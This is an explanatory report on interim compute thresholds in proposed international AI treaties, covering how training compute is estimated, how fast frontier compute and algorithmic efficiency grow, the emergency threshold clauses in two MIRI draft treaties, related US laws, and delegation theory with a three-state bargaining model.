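# Interim compute threshold values issued by a treaty's technical body

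## What an interim compute threshold is, and how fast a fixed one goes out of date

An interim compute threshold is a provisional limit that an AI treaty's expert body sets on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It binds the member states at once and holds until they confirm, change or reject it. Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" once its training has taken more than 10^25 FLOP. One Nvidia H100, a chip that can perform about 10^15 operations a second, would need more than three hundred years at full speed to reach that total.

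No treaty that limits training compute is in force, but researchers have drafted several. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which give figures. The level above which those four would ban a training run outright varies by a factor of a thousand, from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Whatever figure the states pick, they have to keep it up to date. The technology changes within months, but the states may meet once a year and may not agree on a new figure.

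### Why lawmakers use training compute

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty, presumption or ban applies. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's in-house science service, gives the usual reasons for regulating by training compute. A developer can estimate it before training starts, so a regulator can act before the model exists. Outsiders can partly check the figure without seeing the model. Compute also rises with spending, so the burden stays on the best-funded developers.

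There are two ways to make the estimate. One multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the run and the share of peak speed that the chips actually reach, typically 20 to 60 per cent. Meta used 16,384 H100s for its Llama 3.1 405B model. A cluster of that size running for 70 days at 40 per cent of peak would perform about 4 × 10^25 operations. The other method needs only the plan for the run:

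C = 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of model parameters (adjustable values) active at each step, and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. The six comes from two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to calculate how to correct the model. For Llama 3.1 405B, this formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and a much more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25. Even when outsiders have to guess some of the inputs, the two methods usually agree to within a factor of two.

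Compute is fairly easy to estimate for someone with the right information, but it is less clear whether it measures what lawmakers care about. More compute reliably lowers a language model's error in predicting the next token, but Erben and colleagues find it a poor predictor of performance on any individual task. Models with similar compute budgets can differ a lot. xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts that assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Developers can also gain capability with little compute through distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 per cent of the compute.

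For these reasons, Erben and colleagues recommend using the threshold as a filter to pick out the 10 or 20 most advanced models for closer review. A rough filter is workable in the EU because the regulator can also designate models below the threshold. A treaty that bans every run above the threshold has less room for error, because it bans those runs without a closer review and may also miss a dangerous model just below the threshold.

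### What makes a threshold interim

An ordinary treaty has a party conference, where all the states bound by the treaty take the political decisions. Some treaties add a governing council, a smaller group of states that decides between conferences or instead of them. A technical body works below these, and may be an expert secretariat, its head or a scientific committee. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), for example, proposes a council that begins with the United States and China, a technical body that coordinates restrictions and verification, and thresholds that can change after the agreement takes effect.

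An interim value is a new threshold that the technical body issues when it concludes that the number in the treaty is out of date. It binds at once but remains open to a later political decision. If the body could only advise, it would publish a better number, and the old one would stay in force until the states acted. If it could amend the treaty, the new number would replace the old one for good. When the political organ deadlocks over an interim value, whether that value stays in force depends on how the drafters wrote the clause.

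That clause has to specify who issues the value, which direction it may move, within what bounds, for how long, and who confirms it.

Choosing who issues the threshold is mostly a tradeoff between speed and resistance to pressure. The head of a secretariat could act within days. A committee takes longer, but a government or company that wanted a particular number would have to persuade more people.

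The direction in which the technical body may move the threshold matters because states fear different mistakes. A body that can only lower it can tighten the rules but never relax them, which will worry a state with a large AI industry. A state mainly concerned about dangerous models escaping the rules will worry if the body can only raise it. The drafters could limit the damage from a threshold set too low or too high by capping each change at, say, a factor of three, or by fixing a floor and a ceiling that only the party conference can move.

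The duration of an interim value can follow one of two basic rules. Under a lapse rule, the value ends on a set date unless the political organ confirms it. Under a persistence rule, it stays in force until something replaces it. The party conference or the council may confirm the value by whatever majority the treaty requires. Confirmation may also come by tacit consent, where a change binds every state that does not object in time.

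These choices interact. States that would reject an unlimited power for five years might accept one that can change the threshold by a factor of two for six months. How much room the technical body needs depends on how far out of date a fixed threshold gets between meetings, which researchers can measure within limits.

### How fast the numbers move

The best public figures come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a database of AI models. Its *Trends in AI* dashboard, with figures as of 5 November 2026, shows that the training compute of frontier language models (the largest at any given time) has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent interval of 4 to 6. At that rate, training compute doubles every 5.2 months and grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year. Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26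 FLOP, which is already fifty times the EU's figure.

The growth may slow. About a third of it since 2018 has come from longer training runs, and Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. On current trends, frontier developers would reach that limit around 2027. If runs then stopped getting longer and nothing made up for it, growth would fall from five times a year to roughly three. Developers could compensate by buying more chips or linking several clusters.

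The other trend is algorithmic efficiency. Better methods and data keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Policy papers have long assumed a threefold gain each year, a figure that goes back to Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months. That rate now looks low. In February 2026, Anson Ho reviewed the published estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and gave a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. At the high end, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the group behind the Scher draft, estimates that the compute needed halves every two months. The *International AI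 Safety Report 2026* gives a lower range of 2 to 6 times a year, but takes it from a 2024 study.

| Trend | Factor per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Months until a fixed threshold is off by a factor of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training compute, Epoch AI | 5 | 0.70 | 17 |
| Efficiency, older estimate, Epoch AI | 3 | 0.48 | 25 |
| Efficiency, best guess of 2026, Epoch AI | 10 | 1.00 | 12 |
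| The same, low end of the interval | 2 | 0.30 | 40 |
| The same, high end of the interval | 50 | 1.70 | 7 |
| Efficiency, high estimate, MIRI | 60 | 1.76 | 7 |

The efficiency figures vary so widely because of how researchers produce them. A common method is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and measure how quickly the compute fell. Often only a handful of models fit, and the result can be absurd. GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the compute, which would imply a fivefold gain every month, or about 240 million times a year. Other methods fit a statistical model to the whole dataset, which requires the false assumption that every laboratory has equally good software at any given moment. One critic of Ho's earlier work argued that, because of this assumption alone, the true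 rate could be as much as nine times slower than estimated. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" but still thinks a gain of several times a year is likely, because quite different approaches all suggest one.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that much of the measured gain in efficiency comes from a few inventions whose benefit grows with the size of the run. In one comparison, a modern type of network was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If this pattern holds at larger scales, a treaty that froze training at some level would also slow efficiency gains at that level, because developers would no longer benefit from increasing scale. That is far from certain, because the experiments stop at 10^18 FLOP and the paper extrapolates to 10^23. Ho also suspects that better training data, which the experiments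 did not test, explain much of the progress. Even so, a technical body could not assume that the efficiency rate from before the treaty still applied, and would have to measure it again under the new conditions.

A fixed threshold also covers more models over time. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first model above 10^25 FLOP. In mid-2025, Epoch AI counted 33 such models and another 22 that were probably below the line but might not be. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* puts the 2024 pace at about two a month. If that pace merely held, the count would roughly double by the end of 2026.

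Forecasts of how many models will exceed the same threshold differ considerably. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts 103 to 306 models by the end of 2028. Erben and colleagues' projections for dates up to August 2026 have uncertainty bands ranging from 25 to 2,007 models.

Starting with a higher threshold delays the problem by a few years at most. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its cautious scenario has 10 models in 2027 and its aggressive one has 80. These figures cover only publicly known models that meet Epoch's notability test, and they count a model and its later refinements once.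 A regulator that planned to examine a handful of models a year would therefore need many more staff within a few years, or a higher threshold.

### What happens between two annual meetings

If the parties agree on a threshold of 10^26 FLOP in January and meet again a year later, the threshold will be out of date in two ways. At the rates that were standard a couple of years ago, 4.5 times a year for compute and 3 times a year for efficiency, frontier compute rises by 0.65 orders of magnitude between the meetings, and the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by 0.48. With Epoch's current central estimates, frontier compute rises by 0.70 orders of magnitude and the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by 1.0.

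The value the parties should set depends on what they want the threshold to do. At the second meeting, the right value is 5 × 10^26 if the threshold should stay at the same distance from the largest training runs, and 10^25 if it should mark the same level of capability as before. These values differ by a factor of 50 after one year, compared with about 13 under the older rates. If the meeting ends without agreement, the factor will be 2,500 a year later. These figures are very uncertain, since combining the ends of Epoch's intervals gives a factor of anywhere from 8 to 300 after one year.

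The newer efficiency figure widens the gap and also casts doubt on a premise of Erben and colleagues' advice. They had observed that compute was growing faster than efficiency, though they warned that the measurements were uncertain. They also said that thresholds could be forced down if efficiency outpaced compute. Ho's best guess implies that efficiency is already growing faster, but the lower end of his interval is 2, well below the growth rate of compute, so the evidence does not settle the question.

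Even perfect measurements would not settle where to set a threshold. Erben and colleagues want the EU to raise its threshold to 10^26 FLOP, because the regulator can examine only so many models and because society adapts to capabilities that once looked dangerous. They would lower a threshold only as a last resort, since that would bring in many older models. Scher and colleagues put their ban at 10^24 FLOP, because they say nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous and setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low. *The Closing Window* (2026), which cites estimates of efficiency gains from 3 to 60 times a year, argues that a threshold must come down once developers can train catastrophically dangerous models beneath it. All three draw on much the same data but disagree about what a threshold is for and which mistake is worse, and that is partly a political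 judgement. If the treaty text does not state the threshold's purpose, whoever issues an interim value is also choosing that purpose.

Whether the threshold should rise or fall also depends on the type of rule. Under a duty to report, the largest training runs keep growing, which is a reason to raise the threshold, while improving efficiency is a reason to lower it. Under an effective ban, no lawful run exceeds the threshold, so frontier growth is no longer a reason to raise it. Efficiency still improves, perhaps more slowly, so the pressure is mostly to lower it.

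The treaty could avoid delegating power to a technical body by setting the threshold with a formula, such as one order of magnitude below the largest known training run. Erben and colleagues see several problems with this: leading developers could shift the threshold by choosing what to disclose, smaller developers could not plan around it, and the formula would ignore efficiency. They suggest reviews twice a year and lean towards continuous assessment by a permanent expert body. Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025), who would identify the most capable models by benchmark scores instead of compute, also propose an update every six months.

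Six months is a much shorter interval than most party conferences could manage. Even in that time, at current rates, compute grows by a factor of 2.2 and efficiency by a factor of about 3. Training runs commonly last two to six months, so if the threshold changed much more often than every six months, a developer could begin a lawful run and find it over the limit halfway through. Erben and colleagues propose that regulators publish the range in which they expect future thresholds to fall, and they mention a minimum period between changes as one way to keep the rules stable.

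### What the measurements miss

Most developers do not publish their training compute, so many of the figures above are inferred. Epoch AI labels its estimates as accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 30, depending on how much the developer has revealed. When it has no other evidence, it estimates compute from benchmark scores. It tested this method on models whose compute it knew and found an average error of a factor of 2.2. That is accurate enough to estimate a trend, but not to decide whether a model exceeds a threshold. In the test, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B was estimated at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which wrongly put it above the EU's threshold, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24.

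Public data omit models that nobody has announced. Governments are not much better informed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on developers' self-reported figures, with no independent technical means of checking them or detecting undeclared training runs. If a technical body had to set binding values from public data, the errors in that data would be about as large as the changes it was trying to make. Its power to set the threshold would be of little use without reports from developers and some way to verify them.

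A different weakness comes from post-training, the work developers do on a model after it has learned from its main body of text. Much of this is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. DeepSeek used about 20 per cent of the compute for its R1 model on post-training, a share that Erben and colleagues say they would not have expected a year earlier. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model, so the better model was further from the threshold. Public data are too limited to show how fast post-training itself is improving, and Epoch AI's Ho concedes that none of the existing efficiency estimates fully captures it.

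Training thresholds don't count compute spent at inference, when people use the finished model. A developer can improve results at that stage by having the model reason for longer, or produce many answers and keep the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might require only 10^24 in a system that uses repeated inference. It also finds that no existing threshold regime imposes any duty tied to inference. Lowering the training threshold by a factor of 100 would cover such a system, but also a great many harmless ones.

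The better remedy may be to change what counts towards the total. If a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one, the total could be counted as either 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest component, for practicality, and would revisit that if developers began to exploit it. A technical body that could rewrite the counting rules could shift the effective threshold tenfold for such a model without changing the figure in the treaty, so a clause that limits interim values would also have to limit changes to the counting rules.

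## AI agreements and orders that already contain an interim threshold

Two draft treaties from MIRI already contain an interim threshold. In both, one official can change the number, and the change binds every member state immediately but expires after thirty days unless a council of states approves it. The first, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (the "book draft"), is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Scher and colleagues published the second in November 2025 (the "November draft"). No government has adopted either, and both sets of drafters call many of their numbers best guesses.

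The emergency clause is almost identical in the two drafts, but the councils that review its use are very different, so a disputed value could last much longer under the book draft than under the November draft.

### The three thresholds

The November draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23 FLOP. It defines post-training to include any further training of a model that existed before the agreement. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have released the weights of many of them, so governments cannot stop people from using those models, but they can try to stop anyone from making them much more capable.

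Runs above the third threshold, 10^22 FLOP, require supervision. Before such a run starts, the state must report it to the technical body and give the body's staff access to the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run. Developers don't need permission for smaller runs.

The book draft has the same three numbers but a looser approval process. If the treaty's agency does not respond to a report within thirty days, the run may go ahead unless the agency has extended the deadline.

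These thresholds depend on a separate rule that any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips must be in a declared and monitored facility. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so someone with only unmonitored chips could cross the reporting threshold fairly easily but would struggle to reach the ban. If the ban fell to 10^23 FLOP, the same chips would reach it in about ten weeks. A large cut in the training threshold might require a smaller limit on unmonitored clusters, and the emergency clause covers both.

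### The emergency clause

In both drafts, the Director-General, who heads the technical body, normally proposes changes to technical definitions and waits for the council to approve them. Under Article III, however, the Director-General may immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the size of covered clusters or the boundaries of restricted research "in the case where inaction poses a security risk". The change lasts thirty days, after which it needs the council's approval.

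The rules for counting operations are not on that list. Both drafts count either the total number of operations or the equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher. A different counting method could shift the effective threshold even if the number stayed the same. The Director-General could propose such a change but could not impose it in an emergency.

Scher and colleagues also give the Director-General better evidence than the public estimates Epoch AI relies on. Under Article XIII, the technical body can test models that developers have trained within the limits to check whether the thresholds need revision. It can also request copies of models during and after any monitored run. Scher and colleagues want to keep this middle band of monitored training open partly so that the body can see how far training methods have improved despite the ban on research. The body would learn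 less about runs below 10^22 FLOP, which nobody has to report, and would depend largely on whistleblowers and national intelligence agencies to detect secret runs.

They give speed as the reason for the arrangement, which "enables the technical body to carry out rapid decision-making" as long as no council member vetoes the decisions. They also want some protection from the technical body, because overzealous officials could impose restrictions that inconvenience the public for little benefit. Their commentary on Article III cites arms control precedents for the council and for inspections, but none for the emergency clause.

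### One emergency change, from day 0 to day 31

Suppose the technical body tests several models trained with about 5 × 10^23 FLOP and finds that they are already dangerous. The Director-General then lowers the ban threshold from 10^24 to 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

| Day | Book draft | November draft |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The cut binds all member states | The cut binds all member states |
| 1 | If the Director-General consulted the council on day 0 and it has not reached consensus, it votes | The United States or China may be able to veto the cut, depending on how one reads the text |
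| 2 to 29 | The cut continues, with no end date if a majority has approved it | The cut continues while the two governments negotiate, unless one has vetoed it |
| 30 | The thirty days run out | The thirty days run out |
| 31 | The ban is at 3 × 10^23 if a majority approved, otherwise at 10^24 | The ban is at 3 × 10^23 if both governments approved, otherwise at 10^24 |

The council in the book draft has 15 members. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have fixed seats, and the treaty's annual conference elects the other ten for two-year terms. Each member has one vote and nobody has a veto. The Director-General must first seek consensus, but if there is none after 24 hours, a majority of those present and voting decides. Eight votes are enough if all 15 members vote, and six could be enough if only the quorum of ten attends.

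The ten elected members could therefore keep the lower limit in force even if all five permanent members, including the United States and China, opposed it. That makes the interim value hard to block, but either country seems unlikely to join on those terms. Scher and colleagues assume that no agreement is viable without both.

Any positive decision by their two-member council requires consensus, so the cut continues after day 30 only if both governments approve it. Otherwise, the ban returns to 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues argue that a small council makes the agreement more flexible because fewer states have to agree to a change. That is true when the two governments see the danger in the same way, but if they disagree, the lower limit lasts a month at most. Under the book draft, the other 13 members could still confirm it. The two-member council may also admit new members, each with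 a veto.

The emergency power in the book draft matters mainly during the first day and whenever the Director-General cannot get ten members to a meeting. Otherwise, the same council can approve an ordinary change to the thresholds by majority vote after 24 hours.

Article XIV of the November draft allows the technical body to change definitions subject to the council's veto, and MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 likewise describes a body that updates thresholds as needed while council members can veto its decisions. On that reading, if a Director-General made the same cut under both the ordinary and emergency procedures on day 0, and the United States and China both stayed silent, the ordinary cut would still apply after day 30 but the emergency cut would have lapsed. Article III, however, only allows the body to propose ordinary changes. The drafters would need to settle which article prevails,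 because that determines whether a government has to act to keep the new limit or to remove it.

### What the drafts leave open

It is unclear whether an emergency cut to the threshold is guaranteed to last thirty days. The November draft gives each council member a veto over the technical body's decisions, with no exception for emergencies, which suggests that Washington or Beijing could cancel the cut on day 1. But under the emergency clause, changes "remain in effect for thirty days", and the clause mentions the veto only for what happens afterwards. MIRI describes emergency changes as lasting up to thirty days, which would allow an earlier end. If an immediate veto is possible, the interim value binds the United States and China only until one of them objects. The book draft has a milder version of this problem, because a majority could reject the cut on day 1 and the text does not make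 clear whether the cut would end then or on day 30.

Neither draft restricts whether a change raises or lowers the threshold. The condition that inaction pose a security risk fits a cut much better than an increase, but a Director-General under pressure could argue that defenders urgently need a stronger model, for instance to find software flaws before an attacker outside the treaty does. In their commentary on amendments, Scher and colleagues write that relaxing a threshold requires council consensus, but their emergency clause omits that condition.

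A temporary increase in the threshold could do permanent damage. If the ban threshold rose to 10^25 FLOP for thirty days, a developer with 10,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed could complete a run of that size in about 29 days. The old limit would then return, but the model would still exist. In the November draft, the American and Chinese inspectors could still refuse to approve the run, but the book draft has no such second check. A temporary cut would mostly just delay developers. Replacing "changes" with "reductions" for the FLOP thresholds would solve this problem in both drafts.

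The agreement also sets no limit on the size of a change. The Director-General could cut the ban threshold a hundredfold, to 10^22 FLOP, which would outlaw for a month every run that the agreement otherwise permits under supervision.

The drafts have no transitional rule for runs already under way when the threshold falls. Suppose a developer has lawfully started a run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP when the ban threshold drops to 3 × 10^23. A state that discovers a run above the threshold must halt it, and the run can resume only with the technical body's approval. The drafts leave unclear whether the developer could restart on day 31 if the cut had lapsed, or would still need that approval.

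The Director-General could also try to issue the same value again on day 31. Neither draft forbids this or requires new evidence. The council could respond by recalling the Director-General, but in the book draft that takes a two-thirds majority, or ten votes if all 15 members take part. A council that rejected the cut by eight votes to seven would not have enough votes to remove a Director-General who kept reissuing it. In the November draft, recall appears to require consensus. If China supported the cut and the United States opposed it, China could block the recall while the Director-General reissued the cut every month.

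Reissue is a serious problem in the November draft only if the United States has to wait thirty days to veto each emergency change. The Director-General could then make a one-month power permanent with the support of a single council member. If the United States can veto a change at once, it can also cancel each new one. The simplest remedy would be to bar the same or a stricter value for a fixed period after a lapse, unless the technical body produces new evidence.

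Under Article IV of both drafts, the technical body can also pause a run, or a whole class of runs, when monitoring reveals worrying capabilities or behaviour. A pause could have much the same effect as an interim threshold, but it has no thirty-day limit and lasts until the body considers it safe to continue. After the cut to 3 × 10^23 FLOP had lapsed, the Director-General could try to pause all monitored runs above that level. The United States or China could probably veto the pause under the November draft, but the book draft has no individual vetoes. A time limit on interim thresholds would therefore be easy to get around unless the drafters also limited class-wide pauses.

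The body can also loosen the rules outside the emergency clause by exempting activities it considers safe, such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology, even for runs above 10^24 FLOP. The book draft requires two-thirds of the council to approve such an exemption beforehand. In the November draft, the body grants the exemption, and a council member who opposes it has to object.

### Two American laws

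The United States had an interim threshold for about fifteen months, set by the president rather than a technical body. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, told the Department of Commerce to set technical criteria for which AI models and computing clusters companies would have to report, and to keep those criteria up to date. Until the department set them, the order required reporting above 10^26 operations for most models and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, with a separate figure for clusters.

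Those provisional numbers had no expiry date. The Commerce Department proposed a rule in September 2024 but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the provisional numbers lasted as long as the order did. Companies always knew which figure applied, which is the main attraction of a persistence rule. Its weakness is that nothing forced the department to finish. An outdated number did limited harm because the order only required companies to report. A provisional number with no end date would matter much more under a treaty that bans training runs.

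SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. As signed in September 2025, it requires the California Department of Technology to review that definition every year and recommend changes, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. Only the legislature can adopt them, so the figure stays the same unless it acts. This limits California less than it would limit a treaty, because the legislature sits for much of the year and can pass a bill by majority vote. By contrast, the European Commission can change the EU's figure itself, unless the Parliament or the Council objects.

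### Other treaty proposals and the bodies proposed in 2026

In 2023, before either MIRI draft, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a treaty with a global compute cap. It would ban developing AI systems with more than an agreed amount of compute, but states would negotiate the creation of an enforcement agency separately. Until those talks succeeded, no such agency would exist to issue an interim value.

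Governments' 2026 proposals for new bodies are much less specific than the MIRI drafts. On 21 September, the President of the Republic of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a Finnish-Norwegian initiative. Leaders or foreign ministers from 18 other countries signed it, as did the president of the European Commission. The signatories asked UN member states to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

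Such thresholds would be based on what a model can do rather than how much compute went into it, and the signatories did not specify who would set them. In the MIRI drafts, the Director-General acts first and the council then reviews the decision, whereas this institution would call a meeting and leave the response to the states. Its power to set standards could eventually extend to compute thresholds, but these would not be binding unless the states also agreed to that.

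The November draft requires the approval of the United States and China, but neither is on the list of signatories. That same week, Washington was rejecting any push to regulate AI, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI as Yoshua Bengio addresses UN council* (2026).

Canada is promoting a body of its own. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, had discussed an AI safety organisation with his foreign counterparts by September (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*). In November, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers asked EU leaders to support Canada's proposal for an international Technology Stability Board. Uuk's summary of their letter mentions no power to set thresholds (2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Solomon has mostly stressed urgency,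 telling reporters on 3 December that something needed to be set up very quickly (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*).

The board's name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, used to chair. The Financial Stability Board coordinates financial regulators, but its recommendations are not legally binding. If Canada followed the same model, its experts could only advise governments on a compute threshold.

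## Bargaining theory: how expiry and voting rules change the technical body's power

Governments give up little by setting up a board that only advises on compute thresholds, because they can ignore it. They give up much more if a technical body can bind them, even for a few months. How much more depends largely on the clause's rule for what happens if the states then fail to agree. In a simple model with three states, a technical body that issues an interim value may have no lasting influence, or may be able to choose any threshold within a fifty-fold range, depending on that rule.

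### Why states would hand over the decision

Political scientists usually treat delegation as a contract between a principal, who grants authority, and an agent, who uses it. In an AI treaty, the member states would be the principals and the technical body their agent. Hawkins, Lake and colleagues add in *Delegation under anarchy* that the principal must be able to take the authority back.

Bradley and Kelley (2008), in *The Concept of International Delegation*, describe several benefits that could justify delegating this decision to a technical body. One is expertise, since people who test AI models all year will know more about them than diplomats who meet annually. Delegation is also faster, because the body can make decisions without a new negotiation each time. It can make promises more credible too. A government may sincerely agree to a strict threshold and then want to relax it when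 one of its own developers is planning a larger run, but relaxing it is harder if the technical body sets the number.

*Two Logics of Delegation* (Majone, 2001) distinguishes delegation for efficiency from delegation for credibility. States that want efficiency need an agent that does what they would have done with more time and knowledge, so they can keep it under close control. But an agent that follows every new instruction adds no credibility, because the states could tell it to relax the limit. States that want credibility need something closer to a trustee, which holds its power independently of them. A lapse rule suits an agent because its choice expires unless the states approve it, while a persistence rule suits a trustee because its choice stays in force without their approval.

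Governments don't seem to follow this logic very closely. Franchino (2002) examined 601 provisions of EU law that gave powers to the European Commission and found that legal constraints generally went with delegation for credibility, where governments had reason to want a trustee, more than with delegation for efficiency.

An agent can also have less freedom than its formal powers suggest. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of UN weapons inspectors in Iraq, who could choose which sites to visit and how to gather evidence but had little independence, because the United States and other Security Council members kept pressing them for particular results.

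Bradley and Kelley sort delegated authority into eight types. They class the power to change a treaty's technical annexes as regulatory, and the power to amend the treaty itself or issue binding directives as legislative. Setting an interim threshold would normally count as regulatory if the number is in an annex. But Bradley and Kelley admit that the line is unclear and that regulation can become extensive enough to amount to legislation. They judge the extent of a delegation by its legal effect and by the body's independence, which depends partly on how easily states can renegotiate or leave.

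The same power can also burden one state far more than another. Bradley and Kelley contrast the Dominican Republic, which gives up little by accepting nuclear inspections, with Iran, which gives up much more. Likewise, a lower compute threshold would matter most to the few countries whose developers can afford very large runs.

### How rarely they do it

Guzman and Landsidle (2008), in *The Myth of International Delegation*, argue that states almost never hand over binding power on anything important. They looked for counterexamples and found that most of the apparent ones were not real. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances lets a two-thirds majority adjust limits for everyone, but as of 2008 the parties had made every adjustment by consensus. The World Trade Organization also has formal voting rules, but its members had shown no interest in using them.

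One of the cases that Guzman and Landsidle took more seriously comes from nuclear safeguards. Under the Model Additional Protocol of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a majority of the agency's Board of Governors can change the lists of activities and materials that states must declare, and no state has to ratify the change. Guzman and Landsidle call this a real but narrow delegation, with an exception for national security. It is also a weaker delegation than an interim threshold in one respect, because the governors represent states and the experts only advise them.

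In *When, What, and Why do States Choose to Delegate?*, Koremenos (2008) found that almost half of international agreements delegate something, which seems to contradict Guzman and Landsidle. But the most commonly delegated task is settling disputes. Guzman and Landsidle point out that none of the nearly one hundred agreements in her sample gave a third party the authority to make additional rules.

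The two studies measure different things, and Guzman and Landsidle are more convincing on rule-making. Their argument implies that a binding interim value is an unusual request, though not necessarily a bad one. They consider the IAEA power highly desirable because regulating nuclear activity by consensus has obvious problems. Most of their examples also concern lasting decisions, and states might accept a temporary power more readily.

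Hawkins and colleagues expect states to delegate less when their preferences diverge, but that is also when a party conference is most likely to deadlock and an interim value would be most useful.

### Three states and one threshold

A spatial model puts each state's preferred policy, its ideal point, on a line and assumes that the state always prefers the option nearer to it. Tsebelis and Garrett's *The Institutional Foundations of Intergovernmentalism and Supranationalism in the European Union* uses one with seven governments to work out how far the European Commission and Court can depart from what governments want. If overruling them takes a unanimous vote, any policy between the ideal points of the two most extreme governments can stand. If it takes five of the seven governments, only policies between the third and fifth governments' ideal points can stand. If it takes a simple majority,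 only the ideal point of the fourth government, the middle one, can stand.

The same method works for compute thresholds on a logarithmic scale, where 25 means 10^25 FLOP and a step of 0.3 is roughly a doubling. State A wants a threshold of 24.5, B wants 25, and C, which has the largest AI industry, wants 26.2. The treaty sets the threshold at 26. The technical body issues an interim value of 25.3, or about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is one-fifth of the treaty's threshold.

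| State | Ideal point | Distance to 25.3 | Distance to 26 | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24.5 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 25.3 |
| B | 25.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 25.3 |
| C | 26.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 26 |

Under a lapse rule that requires consensus, C refuses to confirm 25.3 and the threshold goes back to 26. The technical body could not have picked a value that both A and C would confirm, because C prefers a new value to 26 only if it lies between 26 and 26.4, and A only if it lies between 23 and 26.

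Under a lapse rule with majority voting, A and B confirm 25.3. If the vote is a plain yes or no, they would confirm anything between 24 and 26, because B prefers every value in that range to going back to 26. The range includes thresholds below 24.5, which are lower than any of the three states wants. Pollack (1999), in *Delegation, Agency and Agenda Setting in the Treaty of Amsterdam*, explains that whoever makes a proposal has most power when the members can adopt it more easily than they can amend it. If the conference could amend the interim value, B would propose 25 and A would vote for it.

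Under a persistence rule that requires consensus for any replacement, 25.3 stays in force because A and B will not agree to raise it and C will not agree to lower it. Any other value from 24.5 to 26.2 would stay for the same reason, a range of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. C can still veto further cuts, but it can no longer use its veto to bring back the old threshold.

| Rule | Final threshold | Interim values that would last |
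|---|---|---|
| Lapse, consensus to confirm | 26 | None |
| Lapse, majority to confirm, no amendments | 25.3 | 24 to 26 |
| Lapse, majority to confirm, amendments allowed | 25 | 25 only |
| Persistence, consensus to replace | 25.3 | 24.5 to 26.2 |
| Persistence, majority to replace | 25 | 25 only |

The technical body issues the same number in every row. With consensus voting, its power is weak if the old threshold returns when the parties do nothing, and close to legislative if the new one stays in force. With majority voting and free amendment, expiry hardly matters in the long run, because A and B will settle on 25 either way.

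If states rarely use the majority votes that treaties allow them, as Guzman and Landsidle's findings suggest, a clause that lets a majority confirm an interim value could in practice work like the first row of the table. Under a persistence rule, the same reluctance to vote would keep the technical body's number in place.

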